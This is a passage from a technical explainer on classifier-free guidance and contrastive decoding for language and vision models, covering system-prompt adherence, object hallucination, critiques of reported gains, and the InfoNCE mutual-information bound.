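At γ = 1.5, the score of "Twenty" before rescaling is 0.28 × 7^0.5 = 0.74. The scores of "I" and "Long" are 0.60 and 0.09. Dividing each score by the total of 1.43 gives the probabilities in the table, and "Twenty" becomes the most likely opening. At γ = 3, the multiplier is the ratio squared. "Twenty" scores 0.28 × 49 = 13.72 and "Long" scores 0.02 × 400 = 8, so "Long" opens more than a third of replies even though the model gave it a probability of only 0.02. Above a γ of about 3.5, "Long" becomes the most likely opening.

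Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, so there are many more chances for an unlikely token to have a high ratio. Sanchez and colleagues ranked a whole vocabulary by the difference in log-probability after the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France". The ranking was sensible over most of the continuation, with "dragon" and "Cathedral" near the top and "Queensland" and "1913" near the bottom. But right after "France", where the model wrote a comma next, the top words were "flipping", "destroying" and "waking".

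### Why the per-token rule is only an approximation

The per-token rule and the formula for whole responses give different distributions, although Sanchez and colleagues present the rule as a way of unrolling the formula. The rule rescales the scores after every token, by a factor that depends on the words so far, while the formula rescales once, over all complete responses.

Suppose that replies to "How old are you?" have two words and begin with "I'm" or "Ask", each with a probability of 0.5 whether or not the model sees the prompt. After "I'm", the prompt raises the probability of "twenty" from 0.1 to 0.9 and lowers that of "fine" from 0.9 to 0.1. After "Ask", "Mum" and "Dad" are equally likely with or without the prompt. At γ = 2, the per-token rule still gives "I'm" a probability of 0.5, because the prompt doesn't affect the first word. The whole-response formula gives "I'm twenty" a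 weight of 0.45²/0.05 = 4.05, "I'm fine" a weight of 0.006, and the other two replies 0.25 each, so 89% of replies begin with "I'm".

The per-token rule undervalues an opening when the words that follow it depend heavily on the prompt. Many specific answers start with ordinary words, so this is a weakness in a method meant to discourage generic answers.

Karan and Du (2025) proved the corresponding result for temperature in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Sharpening each token's distribution differs from sharpening the distribution of whole texts, and in their two-token example the two procedures favour different first tokens. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the condition for them to agree: the product of the per-token rescaling factors must be the same for every text. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) shows a similar mismatch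 in diffusion models, where guidance does not sample from the formula's distribution either.

A sampler can correct the error by developing several partial responses at once and reweighting them while generating. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) tried this for a related method that multiplies together predictions based on several chains of reasoning. With eight partial answers per programming problem, the correction mostly changed the surface form of the answers rather than their performance. Leaving the error uncorrected may be just as harmless for guidance, but the experiment didn't test guidance.

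### What the first experiments found

Sanchez and colleagues tested GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models, with up to 65 billion parameters, on nine standard benchmarks. They compared ordinary prediction with guidance at γ = 1.5. For the version without the prompt, they kept only the prompt's last token. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the smallest and largest LLaMA models on six of the benchmarks.

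| Benchmark | Task | 7B, γ = 1 | 7B, γ = 1.5 | 65B, γ = 1 | 65B, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Predict the last word of a passage | 73.6 | 81.3 | 79.1 | 84.0 |
| SciQ | Answer science questions | 66.3 | 75.4 | 95.1 | 96.6 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the most sensible continuation | 73.0 | 76.9 | 84.1 | 86.3 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no from a passage | 73.1 | 71.8 | 84.8 | 83.0 |
| TriviaQA | Answer general-knowledge questions | 56.0 | 52.7 | 73.3 | 71.8 |
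| WinoGrande | Work out what a word refers to | 67.1 | 65.5 | 77.4 | 76.1 |

On LAMBADA, the 7-billion-parameter model beat the previous best result, 77.9% from Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. Guidance ought to help on this test, because the last word usually depends on the whole passage and a model that attends only to the final sentence will guess something commonplace. With guidance, all four LLaMA models did worse on TriviaQA and BoolQ, and every model of any family did worse on WinoGrande. TriviaQA answers have to come from the model's memory, and emphasising the question adds no knowledge. But this doesn't explain the losses on BoolQ, which supplies the passage that contains the answer.

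Sanchez and colleagues also tested guidance on longer reasoning, using two larger chat models and GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. Guidance made more responses end in an answer that the marking program could read. At low strengths, accuracy also rose. At high strengths, the responses still followed the requested format, but the reasoning got worse and accuracy fell.

Guidance also reduces variety. On a sample of about 33,000 prompts, it lowered the average entropy of the next-token distribution from 5.4 to 4.7. It also changed the order of the most likely tokens, which a lower temperature would not do. In programming tests, the loss of variety hurt a small code model when it had many attempts at each problem. Guidance at γ = 1.1 raised the share of problems it solved on a single attempt from 11.0% to 11.8%, but lowered the share it solved at least once in a hundred attempts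 from 22.0% to 20.1%. At γ = 2, both figures were lower still, at 8.6% and 17.6%.

Guidance runs the model twice for each token, once with the prompt and once without, which nearly doubles the computation. Sanchez and colleagues asked whether the same computation would be better used to run a model twice as large. They found no statistically significant difference on five of the nine benchmarks. Guidance did better on two of the other four, and the larger model did better on two. They conclude that guidance is about as good as doubling the model's size. This slightly overstates the result, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. The smaller model needs less memory, which helps anyone whose hardware can't hold the larger one.

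### Negative prompts

The text to subtract doesn't have to be empty. Users of image generators had already been writing negative prompts, such as "low resolution" or "bad hands", that list what they don't want. For text, with n as the negative prompt, the score of a token becomes

log p(t | n, text so far) + γ [ log p(t | prompt, text so far) − log p(t | n, text so far) ].

When n is empty, the rule is the same as the earlier one. With a well-chosen n, guidance can amplify one detail of a prompt without amplifying the rest, as the "neutral version" baseline in the first section does.

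Sanchez and colleagues used this to make a chatbot follow its system prompt, the instructions a developer sets for a whole conversation. The negative prompt was the chatbot's default instruction, which asked for "an appropriate response", and the positive prompt was an edited version that asked for, say, a sad response. The prompts are otherwise the same, so the difference between the predictions comes from the requested manner.

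They combined 25 system prompts with 46 user questions, generated one response with guidance and one without for each of 1,740 combinations, and asked volunteers which followed the system prompt better and which was more relevant to the user's question. At γ = 3, volunteers chose the guided response 75% of the time for following the system prompt and 52% of the time for relevance, so guidance at that strength didn't seem to make responses less relevant. From γ = 4 upward, relevance suffered. The study collected 611 votes across six guidance strengths. If the votes were evenly spread, the 75% has a margin of error of about eight points, so the preference is still clear.

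One of their examples shows what the volunteers were choosing between. The system prompt asks for enthusiasm, and the user asks about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy used Facebook users' personal data. The ordinary response is a flat summary. The guided one, at γ = 5, begins "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!" and describes the affair as "essentially hacking people's brains". It is less generic than the summary but also less accurate.

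### System prompts in newer models

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested guidance in a study of how reliably models obey system prompts. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a more capable model than the 2023 chatbots, and subtracted the predictions it made without the system prompt. They also added a plausibility threshold that rules out any token less than a tenth as likely as the model's first choice. In the three-token example, this threshold would remove "Long" and leave "Twenty" with a probability of 97% at γ = 3.

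They ran the same tests on a version of the model they had trained further to obey system prompts. The training included direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of chosen and rejected responses. The table shows the percentage of tests passed.

| Test | Original model, γ = 1 | Original model, γ = 1.5 | Further-trained model, γ = 1 | Further-trained model, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
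| Ignoring examples of unrelated tasks | 63.3 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 82.1 |
| Following precise formatting rules (System-IFEval) | 66.6 | 75.5 | 84.0 | 85.1 |
| Resisting attempts to extract or bypass a password | 55.4 | 59.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 |
| Handwritten requests, many in conflict with the system prompt | 51.9 | 54.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 |

The original model's best scores were 78.8% on the first test, at γ = 1.6, and 77.2% on the second, at γ = 1.9. These are large gains for a method that needs no training. On a fifth test, which covers security rules and children's games, no setting changed the original model's score by more than two points. The further-trained model gained little or nothing from guidance on any test, and even without guidance it beat the original model's best guided scores. The further training had apparently already provided much of the benefit that guidance gave the original model,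 with no extra computation per response.

Following a system prompt more closely doesn't always make a response more helpful to the user. In one of the handwritten tests, an assistant writes sales emails and must refuse other work. The user asks it to email Apple's chief executive for help cancelling a subscription. The model passes the test by declining, which is evasive toward the user but is what the developer asked for.

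*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) gets a similar effect by increasing the network's attention to the system prompt. When a model with 0.5 billion parameters was told to answer only in French, this raised the share of samples entirely in French from 31% to 94%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters also began to write about its instructions. When it had to write to a fixed length, the share of responses whose second half discussed the instruction rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%, although much of this was filler after the story had ended. Text about the prompt is highly specific to it, as was DialoGPT's repetition of its prompts. Mu and colleagues saw little improvement from a comparable adjustment of attention.

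*SyRuP* (2026), a decoding method for system prompts, reranks the model's most likely tokens at each step using a contrastive signal and a score for how well each token fits the system prompt.

### Amplifying one part of the input

Guidance can also leave the user's question in both predictions and remove only one other part of the input. The amplified part might be a supplied document, to discourage invented details, or information about the user. He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, did the second. With a for the user's profile and q for the question, they score each token by the per-token version of

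log p(y|a, q) + (γ − 1) [ log p(y|a, q) − log p(y|q) ].

The average of the bracket is the conditional mutual information between profile and response.

This bears on generic answers more directly than the benchmark results do, because the subtracted prediction is the answer the model would give to anybody. In one example, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model explained Newton's second law to someone who says "I am a toddler". At γ = 0, where the profile has no effect, it gave a textbook explanation with F = ma and two cars. At γ = 1, which is ordinary prompting, it compared the law to a "super cool secret code". At γ = 4, it wrote in capital letters, with giggles and bouncing on a knee. The last version is the most specific to the profile, but a toddler would learn no more physics from it.

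He and colleagues also asked 15 people to rate film descriptions written for users with a favourite genre. Each person read the same 70 responses, without knowing the guidance strength γ, and scored how personalised they were from 1 to 5. The scores rose with γ (rank correlation 0.67). The raters judged specificity rather than usefulness, as in the 2015 experiments on MMI.

He et al. deliberately chose films that didn't match the user's preferred genre. In one example, a user who likes comedies asks about *Blade Runner 2049*, a sombre science-fiction film. At lower strengths, the model said the film is not a comedy and the user might not enjoy it. At the highest strength, it described the film's "Replicant humor" and the comic relief in Jared Leto's performance. The researchers count this as successful adaptation, but a comedy fan who chose the film on that advice would probably be disappointed.

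Accuracy on a set of science questions fell by up to 4.6% at γ = 4, and irrelevant or false statements in the profile didn't make it fall further. The calculations became numerically unstable from about γ = 5. The computation roughly doubled, as with other forms of guidance.

Sometimes it is better to compare against the opposite profile than against no profile. He and colleagues point out that "I am of low STEM proficiency" makes any text about science more likely, because it brings up the subject. To measure how far a text reflected low proficiency, they subtracted the prediction for a user with high proficiency, so that the shared subject cancelled out. The same problem would arise with a user's opinion on a controversial topic, because mentioning the topic changes the response whichever side the user takes.

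### Why guidance remains uncommon for text

Guidance has become standard in image generation, but Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2026) write in *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* that it is not widely used for generating text with language models. They give two reasons. First, its gains are too unpredictable in models that take both images and text. Second, developers train image generators on examples with the prompt removed, but models trained to follow instructions are designed to always receive a prompt, so their predictions after an empty one may be a poor baseline.

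Their own baseline adds an instruction to give the wrong answer. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio of the two probabilities then reflects the probability the model assigns to the response being right, rather than how specific the response is to the prompt. They use this contrast during training to decide which tokens should get most of the credit for a good answer, and they generate text without guidance.

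Guidance may also be more useful for images than for text because of the kind of error it corrects there. *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied models that produce an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces text. With or without the prompt, the models tended most strongly to repeat the previous token, and always taking the likeliest token produced images of almost a single colour. Texture showed up mainly in the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. A plain coloured square is the image equivalent of a generic answer like "I don't know", and guidance removes it by cancelling what the two predictions share. Text systems that sample their words, or that have had further training, may have less of this problem even without guidance.

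Diffusion language models, an intermediate case, start from a row of blanks (masks) and fill them in over many steps. Because these models learn by filling in masked text, masking the prompt is a natural way to represent "no prompt". *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) identifies only a few guidance methods for such models, including one that masks the prompt, and proposes another that avoids the second pass.

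The gains have been uneven here too. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Classifier-Free Guidance via Dynamic Low-Confidence Masking*, tested standard guidance on LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 26.1% to 29.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but fell from 35% to 34% on Sudoku puzzles. Five of the ten benchmark scores rose and five fell, mostly by less than a point. Scores were higher, at 33.3% on GPQA and 42% on Sudoku, with a baseline that masks the words the model is least sure of, wherever they occur. Guidance with this baseline amplifies whatever the uncertain words contribute, and much of the prompt may be present in both of the inputs being compared.

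## Contrastive decoding: subtracting a weaker model or a distorted input

Contrastive decoding, in its original form, subtracts what a weaker model would write, whereas guidance subtracts what the same model would write without the prompt. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Contrastive Decoding* for continuing a passage of text, after noticing that the faults of large models, such as repetition and drifting off topic, are more common in small ones. A token to which the large model assigns a much higher probability than the small one does is therefore less likely to be one of those faults.

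### The score and the plausibility constraint

With one strong and one weak model, the score of a response is

log p_strong(y|x) − log p_weak(y|x).

The strong models were GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two OPT models, with 6.7 billion and 13 billion. The weak model was the smallest in the same family, with 100 to 125 million parameters. Li, Holtzman and colleagues computed the score token by token and used beam search to find continuations with a high total score.

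In one of their examples, the text has already mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii, and the large model gives much of its probability to repeating them. The correct next token, "1961", has a probability of only 0.1. The small model is even more likely to repeat them, so the subtraction puts "1961" ahead of "Honolulu". But it also gives a high score to "NetMessage", which makes no sense there. The large model gives "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small one 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, a ratio of about 37,500 and a score of about 10.5. To score as high, "1961" would need a probability below three in a million under the small model.

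Easy tokens have the opposite problem. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the correct token scores only 0.0006, far less than many bad tokens.

The plausibility constraint deals with both cases. It allows a token t only if

p_strong(t | x, text so far) ≥ α · max_w p_strong(w | x, text so far),

where the maximum is the probability of the strong model's favourite token. Li, Holtzman and colleagues set α to 0.1. This excludes "NetMessage" and always allows "1961", because a tenth of the maximum can't exceed 0.1. After "unic", only "orn" is left. In general, when the favourite token has a probability above 1/1.1, or about 91%, no other token can pass and the contrast has no effect.

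Removing the constraint lowered the MAUVE score from 0.92 to 0.01. MAUVE measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human ones, on a scale up to 1.

### What the subtraction rewards

Both models can read the prompt, so the score isn't PMI. Writing each log-probability as PMI plus log p(y) splits the score into two parts:

[ PMI_strong(x, y) − PMI_weak(x, y) ] + [ log p_strong(y) − log p_weak(y) ].

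The first bracket is how much more the strong model depends on the prompt than the weak model does. The second is the strong model's preference for the response regardless of the prompt. Dependence that both models share cancels out. Invented numbers for the prompt "How old are you?" illustrate the result if we ignore the constraint.

| Reply | Strong model, with the prompt | Strong model, over all prompts | Weak model, with the prompt | PMI (strong model) | Contrast |
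|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.22 | −0.69 |
| "Twenty-five" | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.04 | 4.61 | 0 |
| "That's a hard question to answer" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 | 2.30 |

Even a small model predicts a number as the answer to this question, so "Twenty-five" gains nothing. The last reply is completely generic but scores highest because the small model seldom writes it. Contrastive decoding therefore discourages the generic text that weak models produce and may encourage generic text that only strong models produce. Li, Holtzman and colleagues similarly explain that ranking texts by the contrast is the same as ranking them by their PMI with a label identifying which of the two models wrote them.

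If the weak model ignores the prompt, its PMI is zero and nothing is subtracted from the strong model's PMI. Li, Holtzman and colleagues made use of this in their main experiments by showing the weak model only the last token of the prompt. They point out that contrastive decoding becomes MMI decoding if the weak model is a copy of the strong model that doesn't see the prompt. They also tested a weak model that read the whole prompt. The table gives the average similarity between the embeddings of prompt and continuation for GPT-2 XL. Nucleus sampling, the usual method for open-ended text, samples from the most likely tokens, which together have 95% of the probability.

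| Method | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Contrast, weak model reads the whole prompt | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Contrast, weak model reads only the last token | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

Hiding the prompt, the part of the method that resembles PMI, accounts for 61% to 75% of the improvement over nucleus sampling in staying on topic. The difference in model size contributed less. Human judges saw little difference, however, finding the version with the hidden prompt more coherent in 42.4% of comparisons and the other version more coherent in 40.4%.

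### Results in text

Li, Holtzman and colleagues gave the models the first 32 words of a passage and generated 256 more tokens. Averaged over three kinds of text and two models, judges preferred contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency. The advantage was smaller with the larger model. On Wikipedia passages, judges preferred contrastive decoding for coherence by 71.4% to 20.2% with GPT-2 XL and by 55.6% to 24.2% with the 13-billion-parameter OPT.

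The contrastive score identifies repetition much better than it distinguishes human writing from ordinary sampled text. It was 0.21 for repetitive text, 0.62 for human text and 0.59 for sampled text. Likelihood ranked repetitive text above human text, at −0.79 per token compared with −3.20.

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to problems with right answers. They weighted the contrast, which gives the guidance formula with the weak model's prediction replacing the prediction without a prompt. Their usual strength corresponds to γ = 1.5. The strong model was LLaMA with 65 billion parameters, and the weak one had 1.5 billion. On the arithmetic word problems of GSM8K, accuracy was 51.0% with greedy decoding, 57.7% at γ = 1.25, 56.8% at γ = 1.5 and 44.6% at γ = 2.

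Contrastive decoding helps only if the weak model is weak enough. Subtracting a fully trained model with 7 billion parameters lowered accuracy to 49.9%, but subtracting a copy saved early in its training raised it to 57.0%. The gain also disappeared when the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. On TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.9%. In a sample of 100 GSM8K problems, arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8, while misunderstandings and missing steps fell from 46 to 41.

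They also found that solutions copied fewer words from the question under the two-model contrast than under ordinary sampling, presumably because small models copy too and their scores are subtracted. Rewarding PMI, by contrast, can lead a model to repeat its prompt, as DialoGPT did. The two-model contrast added only about 3% to the computation, whereas guidance nearly doubles it.

Researchers still use the method in text models, mostly for specialised purposes.

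- *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) contrasts a model trained to follow instructions with its own earlier version. The resulting text serves as training data for other models, and it emphasises what the later training added.
- *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) uses O'Brien and Lewis's formula in a method for removing toxic content from training data.
- *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) applies the contrast only at tokens where the model is uncertain, which saves computation.
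- *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (2026) speeds up the two-model method by having a cheap program draft several tokens for the models to check. Training the drafter to imitate the contrast didn't reliably help, because the contrast was often smaller than the drafter's own errors.

The weaker prediction can also come from inside the strong model. *LoopCD* (Yu, So and Park, 2026) applies this idea to looped language models, which pass their internal state through the same layers many times before choosing a token. It subtracts an early pass's prediction from the last pass's prediction. This raised the score of one looped model, Huginn, from 33.2% to 36.6% on GSM8K and from 24.4% to 30.5% on a set of programming problems. On the same two tests, the score of another, Ouro, rose from 78.7% to 81.1% and from 69.5% to 74.4%. The added computation slowed the models by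 no more than 2%.

Yu, So and Park also tried subtracting a prediction made after adding random noise to the last pass. Their own contrast did better than this on 17 of 18 scores, so its benefit depends on what they subtracted. They report each method at its best setting, so the reported gains are all probably somewhat larger than a user would see.

### Distorting an image

Other methods use a single model and subtract the predictions it makes from a distorted input. Most of this work concerns models that answer questions about images and sometimes describe objects that aren't there, an error called object hallucination. The theory is that the model relies too much on which objects usually appear together and too little on the image. If so, distorting the image should make the error worse, and subtracting the resulting prediction from the original one should remove the error.

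Three of these methods appear in most of the tests. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction without changing the image. Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the parts of the image that receive the least attention from the model. All three use the plausibility constraint, usually with α = 0.1.

VCD is much closer to PMI than the two-model method is. If the noise removed all information from the image, the score would be the log-ratio of the response's probabilities with and without the image, given the same question. The average of that log-ratio is a conditional mutual information. Testing VCD therefore also tests whether rewarding dependence on one part of the input makes a model use that part better.

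### Why the gains may be a mirage

The usual test is POPE, a set of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The right answer is "Yes" for half of them. The rest ask about absent objects, which are random ones, common ones, or ones that often appear with the objects in the image. The last set is the hardest because of that association. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that contrastive methods improved POPE scores for two reasons unrelated to hallucination.

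One reason is a general shift toward "Yes". Noise hides objects, so a model given a noisy image tends to answer "No", and subtracting its prediction favours "Yes". Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.45 with the clean image and 0.25 with the noisy one. The log-odds of "Yes" are then −0.20 and −1.10. At γ = 2, the contrast adds the difference of 0.90 to the clean value. The result is 0.70, a probability of 67%, so the answer changes to "Yes" whether or not the object is there.

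This helps when the model answers "Yes" too rarely and hurts when it answers "Yes" too often. With greedy decoding on one set of photographs, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an image model with 7 billion parameters, answered "Yes" to 39.2% of the questions about random objects. VCD raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On the hardest questions from another set, the model answered "Yes" 54.0% of the time without VCD and 63.3% with it, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

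Yin, Si and Wang then built two methods that only encourage "Yes". One adds an instruction to answer "Yes" if possible, and the other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the two probabilities are close. Both performed about as well as the contrastive methods on the first set of photographs.

The other reason is the plausibility constraint. Many reports of improvement compared a contrastive method with random sampling, which is a poor way to answer yes/no questions. If a model gives an answer a probability of 80% and such answers are right 80% of the time, always choosing that answer is right 80% of the time, while sampling is right only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports POPE results for four models, with greedy decoding beating nucleus sampling by 2.4 to 16.2 points.

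The constraint turns sampling into greedy decoding whenever the model is confident enough. In an example from Yin, Si and Wang, the model gives the correct answer, "No", a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. The constraint excludes "Yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, so the wrong answer can no longer be sampled.

To measure this effect, they sampled with the constraint but without the contrast. The table gives LLaVA-v1.5-7B's accuracy in percent on the first set of photographs.

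| Method | Random objects | Common objects | Objects that fit the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.6 | 82.4 | 80.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 85.4 | 84.1 | 81.8 |
| Sampling with VCD and the constraint | 87.8 | 85.8 | 81.1 |
| Greedy | 87.1 | 85.8 | 83.6 |
| Greedy with VCD | 88.6 | 86.2 | 81.9 |
| Greedy, with "Yes" in close cases | 89.6 | 87.3 | 83.6 |

The constraint alone explains less than half of VCD's gain over sampling on random objects and about half on common ones. Yin, Si and Wang's claim that it accounts for nearly all the gains is too strong for this set. The shift toward "Yes" probably explains most of the rest, since VCD moved the model's rate of "Yes" answers closer to the correct 50%. On the hardest questions, where a model that made better use of the image should gain most, VCD did worse than both the constraint alone and greedy decoding.

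On this set, ICD and the constraint alone have the same accuracy and the same share of "Yes" answers, to one decimal place. ICD's contrast apparently changed almost nothing, unless someone copied one set of figures over the other by mistake.

The methods also failed at image captioning, where a shift toward "Yes" couldn't help. With greedy decoding, VCD raised the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 21.6% to 25.4%, and SID raised it to 24.9%.

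### Greedy decoding on three newer tests

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues extended the criticism to more recent models in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (July 2026). They asked three models to describe 500 photographs in detail. The table gives the percentage of captions that mentioned an object absent from the photograph, so lower is better.

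| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with VCD and the constraint | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with SID and the constraint | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best on all three models. On the two newer ones, adding a contrast to the constraint made the captions worse. With 500 captions, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the small differences could be due to chance, but the pattern is consistent. Bendre and colleagues compared contrastive sampling with greedy decoding but didn't combine the two for captions. Yin, Si and Wang did combine them, and the contrast still made the captions worse.

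Bendre and colleagues also replaced the contrast with random noise of about the same mean and spread, and kept the constraint. With the noise, 51.4% of LLaVA's captions mentioned an absent object, compared with 57.2% for VCD. The noise version of SID scored 51.5%, about the same as SID.

Another test was whether the contrast distinguishes LLaVA's wrong answers from its right ones. On 9,000 POPE questions, LLaVA answered "Yes" wrongly about 257 times and rightly 3,453 times. VCD raised the log-odds of "Yes" by an average of 3.32 for the wrong answers and 3.60 for the right ones. It moved 96.5% of the wrong answers further toward "Yes", when it should have moved them toward "No". Ranking answers by the size of the shift toward "Yes" would place a wrong answer below a right one 52.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 63.9% for ICD and 69.1% for SID.

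Another control replaced each method's push with its average, applied to every question regardless of the image. Greedy decoding was right on 85.5% of the questions and VCD on 85.0%, but using VCD's average push of 1.23 gave 86.5%. The same replacement raised SID's accuracy from 85.9% to 86.4% and lowered ICD's by 0.1 points. For VCD and SID, the variation in the push between questions, which is the only part that depends on the image, lowered accuracy. The best constant push gave 86.9%, although Bendre and colleagues chose it using the test questions.

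### A partial defence

The closest thing to a reply, *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), confirms both problems. Turning on the constraint improved the scores of four contrastive methods with no change to the contrast, and SID and VCD increased both correct and false "Yes" answers. But another method, AvisC, which alters the model's internal representation of the image, had the intended effect. It raised the share of present objects that the model recognised from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered the share of absent objects it reported from 8.1% to 7.0%, whereas a general shift toward "Yes" would have raised both.

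Chen and colleagues propose measuring the contrast directly. For a real object g and an absent one h, they compute

[ log-score of g with the original input − log-score of g with the distorted input ] − [ the same difference for h ].

A positive value means the contrast favours the real object. They computed it for five options per image on 2,000 images, before applying any constraint. Some methods consistently favoured the real objects, while others made strong corrections in both directions. This helps explain why a stronger contrast improves some methods and harms others.

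Adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so what matters is how differently the contrast changes the scores of two objects. Bendre and colleagues overlook this in one argument. They report that the contrast usually raises or lowers the scores of real and absent objects together, and conclude that it doesn't distinguish them. In their own figures for the ten most likely tokens at each step, SID raised the scores of real objects by 0.34 to 0.70 more than those of absent ones, on all three models. For VCD the difference was between −0.08 and 0.05. These averages mix different points in different captions, but they suggest that SID's contrast carries some information about the image and VCD's carries almost none.

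A contrast that favours real objects may still cause more errors by making captions more detailed. Chen and colleagues found that all five methods they tested made captions more descriptive. In a separate test, they had a model continue either a plain opening or one with more adjectives but no additional objects. The share of continuations that mentioned an absent object was 20.0% after the plain opening and 31.7% after the one with more adjectives.

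### How far this applies to text

The constraint alone doesn't explain the gains in reasoning. O'Brien and Lewis compared their method with greedy decoding, which the constraint can't change because the most likely token always passes. They also tested the constraint alone with sampling. It improved single answers, as it did for images, but brought no benefit when the model solved each problem up to 20 times and gave its most common answer. In that setting, the full method raised accuracy from 68.0% to 74.0%. Yu, So and Park also used greedy decoding as the baseline, and they included a noise control.

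The evidence on open-ended writing is less complete. Li, Holtzman and colleagues compared contrastive search with several sampling methods and with ordinary search, but not with sampling under the same constraint. So some of the improvement in coherence could come from excluding unlikely tokens, and the experiments don't show how much. The gains can't come simply from being close to greedy decoding, which repeated itself so much that its MAUVE score with GPT-2 XL was 0.14 or lower.

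Something similar to the shift toward "Yes" probably happens when contrastive decoding is used to reduce evasive answers. Suppose a model answers questions about a supplied document, and the baseline is its prediction without the document. The baseline will often be "I don't know". A document on the right topic may make that reply less likely even when it doesn't contain the answer, and the contrast will then suppress the reply further. On a test where the document answers most of the questions, this would look like better use of the document, but a fixed penalty on "I don't know" might do just as well.

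A fair test of a contrastive method therefore needs a run with the same constraint, the same way of choosing tokens and no contrast (γ = 1). If the test has only a few possible answers, it also needs a run that applies the method's average change in answer scores to every question. Both runs take little extra compute, because the first requires only one prediction per token and the second can reuse the scores from the contrastive run.

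## Training on matched and mismatched prompts

Guidance needs a second prediction for every token a model writes. Training can make the comparison in advance, so the finished model follows its prompt more closely without extra computation per token. Developers have the model write responses, pair each one with its own prompt and with other prompts, and train the model to distinguish the matched pairs from the mismatched ones. They don't need human ratings because they already know which prompt produced which response.

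### InfoNCE

InfoNCE, a loss from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018), trains a network to pick out which of several candidate continuations followed a given context. The other candidates come from elsewhere. The loss is lowest when the network scores each candidate y for a context x in proportion to p(y|x)/p(y), the ratio whose logarithm is the PMI.

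The comparison can also keep the response fixed and vary the prompt. p(y) is then the same for every candidate and cancels, so the score needs only p(y|x), which a language model can compute directly. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) gives this version of the loss. The table applies it to three prompts, with invented probabilities. Bold marks the prompt that produced each response.

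| Response | "How old are you?" | "What is your name?" | "Where do you live?" | Share of the true prompt | log(3 × share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Twenty-five" | **0.04** | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 99.5% | 1.09 |
| "Robert" | 0.0001 | **0.02** | 0.0001 | 99.0% | 1.09 |
| "I don't know" | 0.10 | 0.08 | **0.12** | 40.0% | 0.18 |

The share is the bold probability divided by the total of its row. InfoNCE is the average of −log(share), which is 0.31 here. Subtracting it from log 3 gives the average of the last column, 0.79. With three prompts, that average can't exceed log 3, or 1.10, and it is lower here because of the generic reply.

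Averaged over many such grids, log N minus the loss is a lower bound on mutual information. To see why, suppose somebody draws N prompts at random, secretly picks one, and shows you a response to it along with the whole list. Let D be the position of the secret prompt. The information that the response gives about D is

I(D;Y | list) = H(Y | list) − H(Y|X) ≤ H(Y) − H(Y|X) = I(X;Y).

The inequality holds because, on average, seeing the list can't make the response harder to predict. The shares in the table are guesses about D. If they are the best possible guesses, log N minus the loss equals I(D;Y | list), and if they are worse, the difference is smaller. So the difference can't exceed I(X;Y). It also can't exceed log N, because D has only N possible values.

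Van den Oord and colleagues used an approximation to derive the bound, and Poole and colleagues gave the first exact proof. They also showed that leaving the true prompt out of the average turns the lower bound into an upper bound. For this grid the upper bound is 3.86, so with only three prompts, the bounds barely narrow down the true value.

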